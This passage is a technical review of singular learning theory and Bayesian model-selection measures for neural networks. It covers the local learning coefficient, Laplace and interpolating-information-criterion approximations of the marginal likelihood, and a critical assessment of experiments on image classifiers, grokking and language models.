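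In the linear network with the spare hidden unit, if the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the Hessian has rank 12 and $2\lambda(w^*)$ is 14. The difference comes from terms above second order, which the Hessian omits. The difference can be much larger, as with the loss $\sum_i w_i^4$ with 1,000 parameters, where the Hessian at the minimum is zero but the LLC is 250. A small LLC guarantees a low rank, but the converse is false.

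The covering number is a standard tool for bounding the gap between training and test loss. Take all the parameters within a distance $\delta$ of a best parameter $w_0$, and treat the loss of each one as a function of the data. The covering number $N(\tau)$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\tau$ that cover all these functions. Muta and Imaizumi proved that, for small enough $\delta$,

$$N(\tau) \le \left(1 + \frac{2M}{\tau - C\delta^2}\right)^{2\lambda(w_0)} \quad\text{for } \tau > C\delta^2 ,$$

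where $M$ and $C$ are constants. This requires an analytic loss, a model that can achieve the lowest possible expected loss, and a condition on the gradients that log loss satisfies. Unlike classical bounds, the exponent doesn't contain the number of parameters.

The proof first obtains the bound with the Hessian rank as the exponent, then replaces the rank with the larger number $2\lambda(w_0)$, so the rank gives a tighter bound here than the LLC does. The bound also does not cover radii below $C\delta^2$, where the directions without quadratic curvature start to matter.

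It follows that, with high probability, the expected loss of every parameter in the neighbourhood exceeds its training loss by at most

$$96\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda(w_0)\,M\,b}{n}} + C'\delta^2 + \eta ,$$

where $b$ is the largest possible loss, $C'$ is another constant and $\eta$ is a margin that we can choose. Muta and Imaizumi see this as a theoretical explanation for the observation that solutions with smaller LLCs tend to generalise better. It points in that direction, but the numbers are too large to be useful. Even with $M = b = 1$ and an LLC of 50, the first term falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after about 920,000 examples. The second term never shrinks unless the neighbourhood does.

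They also estimated LLCs for small networks whose true function was zero. With GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, twice the estimate was roughly an upper bound on the number of large Hessian eigenvalues. With ReLU units, which violate the analyticity assumption, the results did not clearly follow the theorem.

### Which failures localising repairs

Localising avoids the problem of several best distributions in most cases. The $\sqrt n$ term in the coin example arose because the posterior could concentrate near either 0.3 or 0.7, and a small neighbourhood of 0.7 excludes 0.3. Similarly, if a network and its mirror image have the same expected loss, a small ball around the trained weights usually contains only one of them. The tie still affects the full posterior, but not the local expansion.

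A ball is also closed and bounded, as Watanabe's theorem requires, even if the weights can take any value. But the definition requires the loss to have a minimum at the ball's centre. The loss of the classifier with noise-free labels had no minimum, because a larger weight always reduced it, so no ball satisfies the definition.

Other failures occur within a single neighbourhood. In Watanabe's example of the nearly circular curve, the best parameter is unique, but the expansion fails in every ball around it. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear whether relatively finite variance is a reasonable assumption for real data. Their expansion also relies on the analyticity assumption, so the theory doesn't establish the expansion for ReLU networks.

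Localising also doesn't help when data are scarce. If we ignore noise and the Gaussian pull, the estimator gives the growth rate of the free energy at $n/\log n$ examples rather than at $n$. For the almost singular network with $\delta = 0.001$, the estimate at 10,000 examples would be about 0.54, while the free energy is growing at a rate of 0.68 and the true coefficient is 1.

The difference can be far greater when there are fewer examples than parameters. In the linear regression with 1,000 parameters and 100 examples, the training loss has curvature in at most 100 directions, so the estimate at the trained solution cannot exceed 50, while the true LLC is 500.

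## What other approximations to the marginal likelihood exist for trained networks?

The local learning coefficient leaves out the free energy's constant terms, which can matter more than the $\log n$ term when there is little data. Other methods estimate the whole free energy from one set of trained weights, without sampling, but they need stronger assumptions, such as a Gaussian posterior or an exact fit to the training data.

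### Laplace's method with the prior included

In *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, MacKay (1992) compared small networks by their marginal likelihood and reported that it correlated well with generalisation when the models suited the problem. He used Laplace's method to expand the product of the likelihood and the prior. The method fails in flat directions when it expands the likelihood alone.

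Suppose that the prior on each weight is normal with mean 0 and variance $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the prior's precision. Let $w^*$ be the most probable setting under the posterior, which is what training with weight decay looks for, and let $h_1, \dots, h_d$ be the eigenvalues of the Hessian of $nL_n$ at $w^*$. The prior adds $\alpha$ to every eigenvalue, and the approximation becomes

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \frac\alpha2\|w^*\|^2 + \frac12\sum_{i=1}^d \log\left(1+\frac{h_i}{\alpha}\right).$$

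The last term is MacKay's Occam penalty, computed direction by direction. In a direction with $h_i = 0$, the posterior is as wide as the prior, so the penalty is $\log 1 = 0$. Zero eigenvalues therefore add nothing to the penalty, even when there are millions of them.

A sharply determined direction adds about $\frac12\log(h_i/\alpha)$, so the result depends on $\alpha$ however much data there is. The usual remedy is to choose the $\alpha$ that minimises $F_n$. If we hold $w^*$ fixed and set the derivative to zero, we get

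$$\alpha\|w^*\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^d \frac{h_i}{h_i+\alpha}.$$

The right-hand side is MacKay's effective number of parameters, the same kind of sum that the LLC estimator gives for a quadratic loss. Suppose the data determine 5,000 directions sharply and leave the others flat. The best $\alpha$ then makes the term $\frac\alpha2\|w^*\|^2$ about 2,500 nats. A prior ten times as wide would remove nearly all of this term but add $2{,}500\log 100$, or about 11,500 nats, to the Occam penalty.

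### Making it work for large networks

The Hessian of a network with ten million weights has $10^{14}$ entries, so nobody can compute its determinant directly. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, replaced it with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. Let $A$ be the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs on the training examples with respect to the weights. It has $nC$ rows for $n$ examples with $C$ outputs each. Let $\Lambda$ contain the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs, which for squared error with noise of variance 1 is the identity matrix. Then

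$$H \approx A^{\top}\Lambda A + \alpha I .$$

The approximation omits a term in which the network's remaining errors multiply its second derivatives. That term is zero when the network fits the data exactly. The matrix that remains has no negative eigenvalues, so its determinant makes sense even if training stopped just short of a minimum.

The data part of $H$ has at most $nC$ nonzero eigenvalues. For a small data set, we can therefore replace the determinant of a $d\times d$ matrix with that of an $nC\times nC$ matrix and get the same answer. This doesn't help much with 50,000 images in ten classes, where the smaller matrix would still have 500,000 rows.

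For such cases, Immer and colleagues used a Kronecker-factored approximation. It ignores interactions between layers, and within each layer it approximates the data part by combining two small matrices. The first depends on the layer's inputs and the second on the gradients at its outputs. If their eigenvalues are $v_j$ and $q_i$, the eigenvalues of the combination are all the products $q_iv_j$, and

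$$\det H \approx \prod_{\text{layers}}\ \prod_{i,j}\,(q_iv_j+\alpha),$$

where each layer may have its own $\alpha$. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Its full block of the Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, while the two factors have two million in total. Optimisers that use the same factors often add a small constant to the eigenvalues for stability. Immer and colleagues left it out, because it would distort the estimate in the same way as a change of prior.

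They also tuned the priors during training. After an initial period, their algorithm pauses training every few epochs (passes through the data) to take several gradient steps on the estimated marginal likelihood, adjusting each layer's $\alpha$ and constants such as the noise variance. The formula assumes that the weights are at the posterior's peak, which isn't true halfway through training, but a correction for this took more computation and worked less well. After training, the same estimate can rank architectures, and those with higher values tended to have higher test accuracy. *Invariance Learning in Deep Neural Networks with Differentiable Laplace Approximations* (2022) extends the approach to learning which changes to an input should not affect the prediction.

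Including the prior keeps the formula's answer finite, but it doesn't make the posterior bell-shaped. Suppose the two-weight network $f(x) = abx$ again has a true output of pure noise, but now has a standard normal prior on each weight. If we ignore the noise in the data, the peak is at the origin and both eigenvalues there are zero, so the formula gives no complexity penalty at any sample size. The exact penalty for a million examples is 5.4 nats. Noise moves the peak slightly away from the origin, and the formula's penalty then grows like $\frac14\log n$, half the leading rate in Watanabe's expansion. The formula therefore underestimates the penalty for this network, whereas BIC overestimated it.

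### Integrating over predictions instead of weights

When a network has more weights than training examples, the weight values that fit the data exactly usually form a surface in parameter space, and a Gaussian cannot match its shape. Hodgkinson and colleagues avoid this problem by rewriting the marginal likelihood as an integral over the network's predictions.

Take one output per example, and let $\mathbf f(w)$ be the list of the network's outputs on the $n$ training inputs. The likelihood depends on the weights only through this list, so

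$$Z_n = \int \varphi(w)\,p(y\mid \mathbf f(w))\,dw = \int \varphi^*(z)\,p(y\mid z)\,dz ,$$

where $\varphi^*$ is the density of the outputs when we draw the weights from the prior. The second integral has $n$ dimensions instead of $d$. Hodgkinson and colleagues call the equality Bayesian duality. As a function of $z$, the likelihood has a single peak at the observed labels $y$, and Laplace's method works there. As the noise level of the model goes to zero, $Z_n$ approaches $\varphi^*(y)$, the density that random networks give to the labels actually observed.

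To find $\varphi^*(y)$ we still have to integrate over the exact fits. The change of variables gives

$$\varphi^*(y) = \int_{\mathbf f(w)=y}\frac{\varphi(w)}{\sqrt{\det AA^{\top}}}\;dw ,$$

with the integral running over the surface. The determinant measures how strongly the outputs respond to the weights. If they respond strongly, a narrow band of weights covers a wide range of outputs, and each output gets less density.

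The last step is a second Laplace approximation, this time on the surface. Write the prior as $e^{-R(w)/\tau}$, up to a constant, where $R$ is a regulariser such as $\frac12\|w\|^2$ and $\tau$ sets the prior's width. Let $\bar w$ be the most probable setting under the prior and $w^*$ the most probable exact fit. For small $\tau$,

$$F_n \approx \frac{R(w^*)-R(\bar w)}{\tau} + \frac n2\log 2\pi\tau + \frac12\log\det AA^{\top} + \frac12\log\kappa ,$$

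where $\kappa$ compares the curvature of $R$ along the surface at $w^*$ with its curvature in the whole space at $\bar w$. The value of $\tau$ that minimises this expression is $2[R(w^*)-R(\bar w)]/n$. Substituting it, multiplying by $2/n$ and dropping constants gives the interpolating information criterion, or IIC:

$$\mathrm{IIC} = \log\big[R(w^*)-R(\bar w)\big] + \frac1n\log\det AA^{\top} + \frac1n\log\kappa - \log n .$$

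The first term is large if fitting the data requires weights far from where the prior puts them. The second measures sharpness. At an exact fit with squared error, $AA^{\top}$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the Hessian of the loss, up to a constant factor, but none of its zero eigenvalues. The curvature term is large if the prior falls off quickly along the surface, so that few other exact fits are plausible. Since the free energy is $n/2$ times the criterion plus a constant, a difference of 0.1 in the criterion with 1,000 examples is a difference of 50 nats in free energy.

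A model with two parameters shows how accurate the approximation can be and where it fails. The model is $f(x) = abx$, fitted to a single example with $x=1$ and a positive label $y$, using $R = \frac12(a^2+b^2)$. The exact fits lie on the curve $ab = y$, and the two closest to the origin are $a=b=\sqrt y$ and $a=b=-\sqrt y$. The exact free energy, with the best $\tau$, is $\log y + 1.91$. The approximation gives $\log y + 2.46$, or $\log y + 1.77$ if we count both fits. If the label is zero, the exact fits are the lines $a=0$ and $b=0$, and the closest fit to the origin is the origin itself. The determinant is zero there, so the criterion is undefined.

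Hodgkinson and colleagues rule this out by assuming that $A$ has full rank at every exact fit, which means small changes to the weights can move the $n$ outputs independently. They also assume a unique $w^*$. The criterion therefore allows a continuum of equivalent parameters, but not the kind of crossing Watanabe's theory handles.

### Linear models and double descent

For linear regression with a normal prior, $\kappa = 1$ and the criterion is

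$$\mathrm{IIC} = 2\log\|w^*\| + \frac1n\log\det XX^{\top} - \log n ,$$

where $X$ contains the training inputs, $w^*$ is the shortest weight vector that fits them exactly, and constants are again left out. Apart from the constants, this is the exact free energy in the limit of zero noise, with no error from Laplace's method. Multiplying all the inputs by ten makes $w^*$ ten times shorter, which lowers the first term by $2\log 10$ and raises the second by the same amount. The choice of units therefore doesn't matter.

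Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the formula on random features of handwritten digits, using 100 random samples of 1,000 images. As a linear model gains features, its test error typically falls, rises to a peak where the model has just enough features to fit the data exactly, and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. BIC below the peak and the IIC above it followed this pattern, except near the peak.

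Duality, in which the number of parameters and the number of examples swap roles, suggests why a larger model can have a higher marginal likelihood. If the prior variance of each weight is $1/d$, then $\varphi^*$ can sharpen as $d$ grows, just as a likelihood sharpens with more data.

Hu and Hodgkinson extended the criterion to linear models that choose the exact fit with the smallest $\sum_j|w_j|^p$. For $p > 2$, the criterion exists only up to $d = np/(p-2)$, which is 3,000 parameters for $p = 3$ and 1,000 examples. Beyond that limit, the free energy keeps falling as the prior narrows, so there is no best $\tau$. They regard this as a failure of the marginal likelihood itself. For $p = 1$, the penalty used to produce sparse solutions, the best fit is at a corner where Laplace's method doesn't apply, so they replaced the curvature with the volume of a region of exact fits around the corner.

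With $p=2$ and $p=3$, the regularisation term fell and the sharpness term rose as they added random features. With $p=1$ both fell. On seven of eight data sets, the rank correlation between the criterion and test error was above 0.93 for every penalty, and on the eighth it was about 0.8. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because only the number of features varied within each data set. If test error falls steadily with that number, any quantity that also falls steadily will have a rank correlation of one with it. The criterion also followed the test error with polynomial features, which are a better test because adding more of them doesn't steadily improve predictions.

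### The PAC-Bayes reading

Hodgkinson, Salomone and colleagues (2023), in *A PAC-Bayesian Perspective on the Interpolating Information Criterion*, turned the criterion into a bound on test error. For one output per example, and leaving out terms that vanish in their limits, it states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$2\,\mathbb E[L(w)] \le 1 + \log 2\pi + \mathrm{IIC} + P + \frac2n\log\frac1\delta .$$

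Here $L$ is the mean squared error on new data, the average is over exact fits weighted by the prior, and $P$ depends on the noise in the data but not on the result of training. The model's noise level is taken to zero first, and then $n$ grows.

As printed, the bound can't be right in general. One counterexample is a linear model with inputs of length 1 and labels generated by a weight vector of length 1. With 10,000 examples, the regularisation term is at most $\log\frac12 = -0.7$, the sharpness term is at most zero, the curvature term is zero, and $-\log n$ is $-9.2$. Since $P$ is at most 2, the right-hand side is below $-5$, but a squared error can't be negative. The likely cause is the limit of zero noise. A posterior that lies entirely on the surface of exact fits has an infinite divergence from the prior, and the criterion keeps only a finite part of it. The bound of Germain and colleagues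 avoids the problem by using log loss with a fixed noise level. The IIC still approximates the free energy, but it has no guarantee about test error.

The criterion is difficult to apply to a real network for two further reasons. First, the regulariser $R$ has to describe everything that determines which exact fit training reaches, including the initial weights and the optimiser, and nobody has a full description of these factors. Second, the derivation assumes squared error. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, no finite weights reach zero loss, so Hodgkinson and colleagues suggest training classifiers with a squared-error score.

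### Free energy from the last layer

Wilson and colleagues avoid most of the computation by considering only the final layer and treating the earlier layers' output as fixed features. Let $\Phi$ be the matrix of features, with one row per training example, and let $W$ be the final layer's weights, so the outputs are $\Phi W$. With squared error and a normal prior on $W$, the model is Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact formula for the free energy. Apart from constants, the formula contains the log-determinant of $\Phi\Phi^{\top}$ and a term that measures how well the labels $Y$ align with the features.

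Their two main assumptions are that the network fits the training labels exactly and that $W$ is the smallest matrix that does so with these features. They also require the features to span only as many directions as there are outputs. Under these conditions, $W$ and $Y$ determine $\Phi\Phi^{\top}$. The alignment term becomes the sum of the squared weights, and the log-determinant becomes a term in $Y$ alone, minus the log-determinant of $W^{\top}W$. The $Y$ term is the same for all networks trained on the same data, so it drops out of comparisons.

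Let $u_1,\dots,u_C$ be the eigenvalues of $W^{\top}W$ for a network with $C$ outputs. After rescaling the terms, Wilson and colleagues arrive at

$$\mathcal F(W) = \frac12\left[\frac{\rho}{C}\sum_{i=1}^C u_i - \frac1C\sum_{i=1}^C\log u_i + \log\frac{2\pi}{\rho}\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the strength of the regularisation. (They write it as $\lambda$, but it has nothing to do with the learning coefficient.) The formula needs neither training data nor test data.

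It is smallest when $\rho = C/\sum_i u_i$. Substituting this value leaves, apart from a constant, half the logarithm of the ratio of the eigenvalues' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. This term is zero when all the eigenvalues are equal and grows as they become more uneven. For two outputs with eigenvalues 1 and 9, the means are 5 and 3, so the term is 0.26.

The assumption about the features is strong. For an image classifier with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, it requires the features of every training image to lie in a 1,000-dimensional subspace. Wilson and colleagues point to neural collapse, the tendency of each class's features to cluster around a single point late in training. The assumptions hold less well for language models. These models often don't fit their training text exactly, and they have more possible output tokens than features, so Wilson and colleagues use $WW^{\top}$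 in place of $W^{\top}W$.

### How well the last-layer formula ranks models

Wilson and colleagues compared the formula with the published accuracy of finished models. A negative correlation means that lower free energy goes with higher accuracy.

| Models | Measure of accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers from the torchvision library, without dropout or vision transformers | ImageNet, top five guesses | −0.71 |
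| Six Pythia language models, 410 million to 12 billion parameters | LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | −0.66 |
| Six Qwen3.5 language models, 2 to 397 billion parameters | MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | −0.77 |
| Image classifiers with dropout before the last layer | ImageNet, top five guesses | 0.00 |
| Vision transformers | ImageNet, top five guesses | 0.14 |

The result for ordinary image classifiers is the most convincing, because it spans several architectures. On the same models, earlier measures based on the weights had correlations between 0.35 and 0.58 in absolute value, mostly with the wrong sign. But the image-classifier result leaves out two classes of model for which the formula failed. With six language models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as strong in the predicted direction about 9 per cent of the time for Pythia and 5 per cent for Qwen3.5. Larger models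 in a family also tend to score higher, so the parameter count might rank them just as well. Wilson and colleagues also note that the $WW^{\top}$ version doesn't strictly allow comparisons between models with different numbers of features, such as these.

They also followed single networks through training, where the correlation between free energy and test error was above 0.9 for both image and language models. But for the image models, they set $\rho$ using the weights from the epoch with the lowest test error. If the eigenvalues keep the same proportions, the formula is lowest exactly when the weights have the size they had at that epoch, so this choice of $\rho$ accounts for part of the correlation. When they recalculated $\rho$ at every epoch instead, the correlation for image models was poor. For language models, it was strong with either choice.

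The paper's larger aim is to explain why networks whose weight matrices have heavy-tailed eigenvalues, with a few very large ones, often perform well. In the random-matrix model that Wilson and colleagues use for the eigenvalues, the spectrum of an untrained, random matrix has the lowest free energy, which means the formula doesn't favour heavy tails as such. But a random matrix generally can't fit the data, so they interpret the formula as favouring, among networks that do fit, those whose spectra stay closest to random.

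### The approximations compared

The table lists these methods alongside those from earlier sections. The LLC estimator and the learning capacity measure how complexity affects the free energy or the loss as data are added, and the others approximate the free energy itself.

| Method | Limit or condition | Allows non-identifiable parameters? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIC | Many examples, fixed regular model | No | Training data |
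| Laplace with a prior | Posterior close to one bell curve | Partly: flat directions, but not crossings | Training data and a prior |
| Watanabe's expansion | Many examples, fixed model, one best distribution | Yes | The true distribution, to find λ |
| Nagayasu and Watanabe's expansion | Many examples, fixed model, finitely many best distributions | Yes | The true distribution |
| sBIC | Many examples, finite set of nested models | Yes | Training data and λ for each pair of models |
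| WBIC | Many examples, fixed model | Yes | Training data and posterior samples |
| LLC estimator | Many examples, one neighbourhood | Yes | Training data and samples near the solution |
| Hanin and Zlokapa's formula | Deep linear network with an exact fit | Yes | Training data |
| Learning capacity | None, but the loss must vary smoothly with n | Yes | Many training runs and held-out data |
| IIC | Exact fit, zero noise, narrow prior | Yes, if the exact fits form a smooth surface | Training data and a known regulariser |
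| Last-layer free energy | Exact fit, zero noise, smallest last-layer weights | Yes, since earlier layers enter only through their features | Last-layer weights; for image models during training, also test error |

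## Do these measures predict how well real networks generalise?

The exact free energy may rank networks wrongly because it includes losses on early examples that no longer affect predictions, while a crude approximation may still rank them correctly. Experiments on trained networks are therefore needed to test whether these measures are useful. Most of these experiments report a correlation with test accuracy. That correlation is weak evidence if it doesn't hold across architectures, or if the training loss or a held-out set would have predicted accuracy just as well. Showing that a low free energy causes good generalisation would also require changing the free energy and measuring the effect on generalisation.

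### Laplace evidence across architectures

The main evidence for the Laplace approximation comes from experiments by Immer and colleagues. They compared about 40 networks of different widths and depths at a time, and networks with a higher estimated marginal likelihood tended to have higher test accuracy. The estimates also matched the usual ranking of architectures, in which residual networks (ResNets, whose layers add their output to their input) do better than ordinary convolutional networks, which do better than fully connected ones.

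The correlation between marginal likelihood and accuracy holds across architectures, but architecture families differ so much in accuracy that a measure could correlate with it overall without correctly ranking the networks within a family. Among networks of similar accuracy, the smaller ones tended to have higher marginal likelihood. Immer and colleagues consider this desirable, and it is if we want the simplest adequate network, but it doesn't help predict accuracy.

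They also compared two networks with the same architecture. They had tuned the priors of one during training to raise its estimated marginal likelihood. The other had overfitted, with higher training accuracy but lower test accuracy. The Laplace estimate of the marginal likelihood was higher for the network that generalised better, whereas choosing by training accuracy would have selected the other. This comparison covers only one pair, but on a range of regression and classification benchmarks, tuning by marginal likelihood matched or beat tuning by cross-validation. The benchmark results are stronger evidence than a correlation because they used the estimate to tune the networks, which then predicted well.

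By contrast, Lotfi and colleagues found in their experiments that the marginal likelihood of trained architectures could be negatively correlated with generalisation. They attributed this partly to the marginal likelihood including losses on the first data points, and partly to the Laplace approximation, which covers only one peak of the posterior.

They illustrate the second problem with a one-parameter model. The data are normal with mean $\sin w$ and variance 1, and the prior on $w$ is uniform between $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. The sine repeats, so a prior ten times as wide contains about ten times as many equally good peaks, and the true marginal likelihood hardly changes. The Laplace estimate counts only one peak, so it falls by a factor of ten, or 2.3 nats on the log scale, which would wrongly favour the narrower prior. A neural network also has many separate solutions, and a wide prior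 may cover more of the useful ones.

Lotfi and colleagues add that the Laplace formula heavily penalises models with many parameters. When the formula includes the prior, it heavily penalises only the parameters that the data determine, and the penalty depends on the prior's width. If we compare architectures under one fixed prior, their ranking may therefore reflect the choice of prior. Tuning each network's prior, as Immer and colleagues do, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

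The two sets of results are compatible. One shows that the estimate can track accuracy when each network has a tuned prior, and the other shows that the relationship can reverse. The review *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) repeats the criticisms about the single peak and the prior's variance but still calls the marginal likelihood "a reasonable approach to model selection". That seems fair for choosing roughly between very different architectures, but too favourable for choosing between similar ones.

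### Skipping the first examples

Like Fong and Holmes, Lotfi and colleagues leave the early losses out of the sum. The losses from example $m$ onwards add up to $F_n - F_{m-1}$, and the negative of this sum is the conditional log marginal likelihood. In their experiments it agreed with generalisation better than the full marginal likelihood did, over a range of dataset sizes. They also used it to tune a Gaussian process that takes its inputs from a neural network. The conditional version can be estimated by sampling parameters from the posterior after $m-1$ examples. The full version requires an average over the prior, and random draws from a network's prior almost never fit the data.

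Lotfi and colleagues expect the conditional marginal likelihood to help most when data are scarce. They don't expect it to prevent overfitting, because optimising it means fitting the examples meant to test the model.

The conditional marginal likelihood can still choose the wrong model, because it averages the loss over part of the learning curve (Kirsch 2023, *Bayesian Model Selection*). A model whose prior suits the data may do better early on, and a model with a worse prior but a better set of distributions may overtake it later. If that happens after example $m$, the average can still favour the first model.

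The two coin models from earlier show how this happens. Suppose the true probability of heads is 0.55 and we have 150 tosses. The fair-coin model is slightly wrong, and more tosses don't improve it. The model with unknown $w$ starts with a higher expected error but has the lower one after about 100 tosses. The table gives the expected loss, in nats, above that of the true distribution.

| Tosses scored | Fair coin | Unknown $w$ | Lower loss |
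|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.75 | 1.8 | fair coin |
| Last 135 | 0.68 | 1.1 | fair coin |
| Last 75 | 0.38 | 0.34 | unknown $w$ |
| The next toss | 0.0050 | 0.0033 | unknown $w$ |

Skipping the first tenth of the data is not enough here, and skipping half is barely enough. With unlimited data the average scores rank the models the same way, but Kirsch warns that they may still disagree even with a lot of data. The same objection applies to measures based on how fast a network's training loss falls.

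A larger $m$ brings the conditional score closer to an ordinary validation loss, which is computed by training on one part of the data and testing on the rest. With the conditional score, though, the model keeps learning from the test examples as they are scored. Both methods set data aside, so the conditional score is worth its extra computation only if it predicts generalisation better than the validation loss, not just better than the full marginal likelihood.

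### Training settings and the local learning coefficient

The best-known evidence on the local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from image classifiers. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They varied one training setting at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds.

| Setting varied | Range | Other settings | Training steps |
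|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batches of 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batches of 512 | 20,000 |

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were all associated with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The results for learning rate and batch size were similar when Lau and colleagues added momentum. Training loss fell to about zero in most runs, so it did not visibly differ between them. The settings influence which of many perfect fits training reaches, even though no term in the loss favours a simpler one. Researchers call this effect implicit regularisation. An explicit penalty on large weights also lowered the LLC.

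These experiments intervene on the training settings, not on the LLC itself, so a higher learning rate could lower the LLC and raise accuracy through separate mechanisms. The three rows of the table are also closer to one experiment than to three independent ones, because all three changes make gradient descent noisier.

The batch-size runs also differ in how many times they pass through the data. With 50,000 training images, 100,000 steps make 32 passes with batches of 16 and 2,048 passes with batches of 1,024. The networks with the highest LLCs in this comparison had therefore trained on each image 64 times as often as those with the lowest. If the LLC rises with prolonged training, the extra passes alone could produce part of the pattern.

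The training loss may also contain more information than a plot suggests. When a classifier gives the right label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, with $\varepsilon$ small, its loss is about $\varepsilon$, and with two classes the curvature of the loss with respect to the output is also about $\varepsilon$. Training losses of 0.001 and 0.0001 both look like zero on a plot, but other things being equal, the second network's loss surface has about a tenth of the curvature. The LLC estimator would detect this difference. The logarithm of the training loss might therefore have ranked some of these runs as well as the LLC did.

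The true LLC of a ResNet is unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between networks that differ in one respect. They used the same sampler settings within each experiment. In a few cases the sampler diverged or gave a negative estimate, and they removed these by hand. They say this widened the error bars without changing the curves. The experiments used one architecture and one dataset, so they don't show whether the LLC could rank a ResNet against a different kind of network.

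### Changing the optimiser midway

Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) intervened more directly by changing the optimiser partway through training. *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD* compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with natural gradient descent (NGD), which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix and so takes larger steps in directions where the model's distribution hardly changes. They expected NGD to leave the flat regions where SGD tends to settle.

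The Fisher matrix of a singular model may have no inverse, so in practice NGD adds a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting it. The larger this multiple, the more NGD behaves like SGD. Saghir and colleagues varied it to move gradually between the two optimisers, using fully connected and small convolutional networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). NGD led to higher LLC estimates than SGD over a range of network sizes, and the estimates fell as they made NGD more like SGD.

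They then trained a network with SGD until its LLC had stabilised, copied it, and continued training one copy with SGD and the other with NGD. The LLC of the NGD copy often rose, while that of the SGD copy stayed level or rose more slowly. In some runs the two copies behaved alike until a higher learning rate made the NGD copy's LLC rise. To check whether larger steps alone were responsible, they raised the SGD learning rate a hundredfold, but the LLC did not rise.

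This is good evidence that the choice of optimiser affects the LLC, but not that the LLC predicts generalisation, because Saghir and colleagues do not establish that the NGD solutions predict worse. In the check with the higher SGD learning rate, the training and validation losses both fell sharply, so the training loss was a sufficient guide to the validation loss. The trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) was also higher with NGD, so this older measure of curvature, which takes less compute, would have separated the optimisers too.

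### Grokking

Training loss can't explain grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data. This often occurs in modular addition, where a network first memorises the sums in its training set and much later learns a rule that works for the others.

Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, interpret grokking as a move between two basins of low training loss. In their account, the memorising basin has a higher LLC than the generalising one, so the Bayesian posterior gives more weight to the generalising one. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units and squared activations to add modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the 2,809 possible sums. Over 100 random seeds, the average LLC rose to a peak and then declined as validation accuracy increased. They estimated the LLC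 from the training data alone, but its curve closely resembled that of the validation loss.

The Hessian trace behaved almost the same way, peaking before the network generalised and then falling with the LLC. The two diverged only after accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling and the trace rose again. The LLC had little advantage over the trace during the transition, when a predictor would be useful.

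The relationship also does not hold across networks of different sizes. When Cullen and colleagues varied the number of hidden units, the final LLC grew in proportion to that number, although networks of every width eventually generalised. A wide network that has learned the rule can therefore have a higher LLC than a narrow one that has only memorised the training data.

Their theoretical formulas do not establish the ordering of the basins either. For a generic solution with $K$ hidden units and sums modulo $p$, they derive an LLC of $\frac12K(3p-1)$ for the generalising basin. With the values above this is 80,896, just below 81,408, which is half the parameter count. For the memorising solution they give a range from $\frac12p(2p-1)$ to $\frac12pK$, or about 2,800 to 27,100. Taken at face value, these formulas give the generalising solution a much higher LLC.

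The comparison is unfair because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, which leaves out most of the parameters. The generalising formula also assumes that every hidden unit does something different. Cullen and colleagues note that if only some units are distinct, only those should be counted. Each distinct unit adds 79 to the LLC, so the generalising value falls below 27,100 if there are 343 or fewer distinct units. The claim that grokking leads to a lower LLC therefore depends on the measured curves, which come from one type of network on one task.

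Higher learning rates shortened the delay between memorising and generalising and lowered the peak of the LLC. As with ResNet18, the learning rate could have caused both changes.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the free energy predicts how long grokking takes. The idea comes from chemistry, where the time a reaction takes depends exponentially on an energy barrier. Of 500 networks trained on the same addition task, 168 grokked. Among these, the change in free energy was related to the logarithm of the time to grok, but the points scattered widely around the fitted line. The slope is also hard to interpret, because the printed hypothesis implies a positive slope, while Lakkapragada counts the negative slope in the data as support. Moreover, the time a reaction takes depends on the height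 of the barrier between two states, which the difference in their free energies doesn't determine.

The study estimated LLCs only for the networks that grokked, so it can't show whether the LLC distinguishes them from the 332 that did not. A second experiment used 60 very small networks that learn in distinct stages. The sign of the slope in that experiment depended on the method for detecting the stages, and Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

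A footnote in the same paper describes a clearer failure. On a sine-wave fitting task, Lakkapragada compared a wide ReLU network that memorised with a linear model that used sine and cosine features and generalised. The memorising network had the lower LLC. It has many redundant weights, which lower its LLC whether or not its predictions are good.

### Language models

Large language models pose a different difficulty because their LLC can rise while their predictions improve. Urdshals and colleagues studied saved versions (checkpoints) of the Pythia language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights to a limited number of values and found the fewest values that kept the increase in loss to at most 0.5 nats. Checkpoints with higher LLCs needed more values. The relationship was close to linear over much of training, with an $R^2$ of 0.98, although the fits left out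 some checkpoints.

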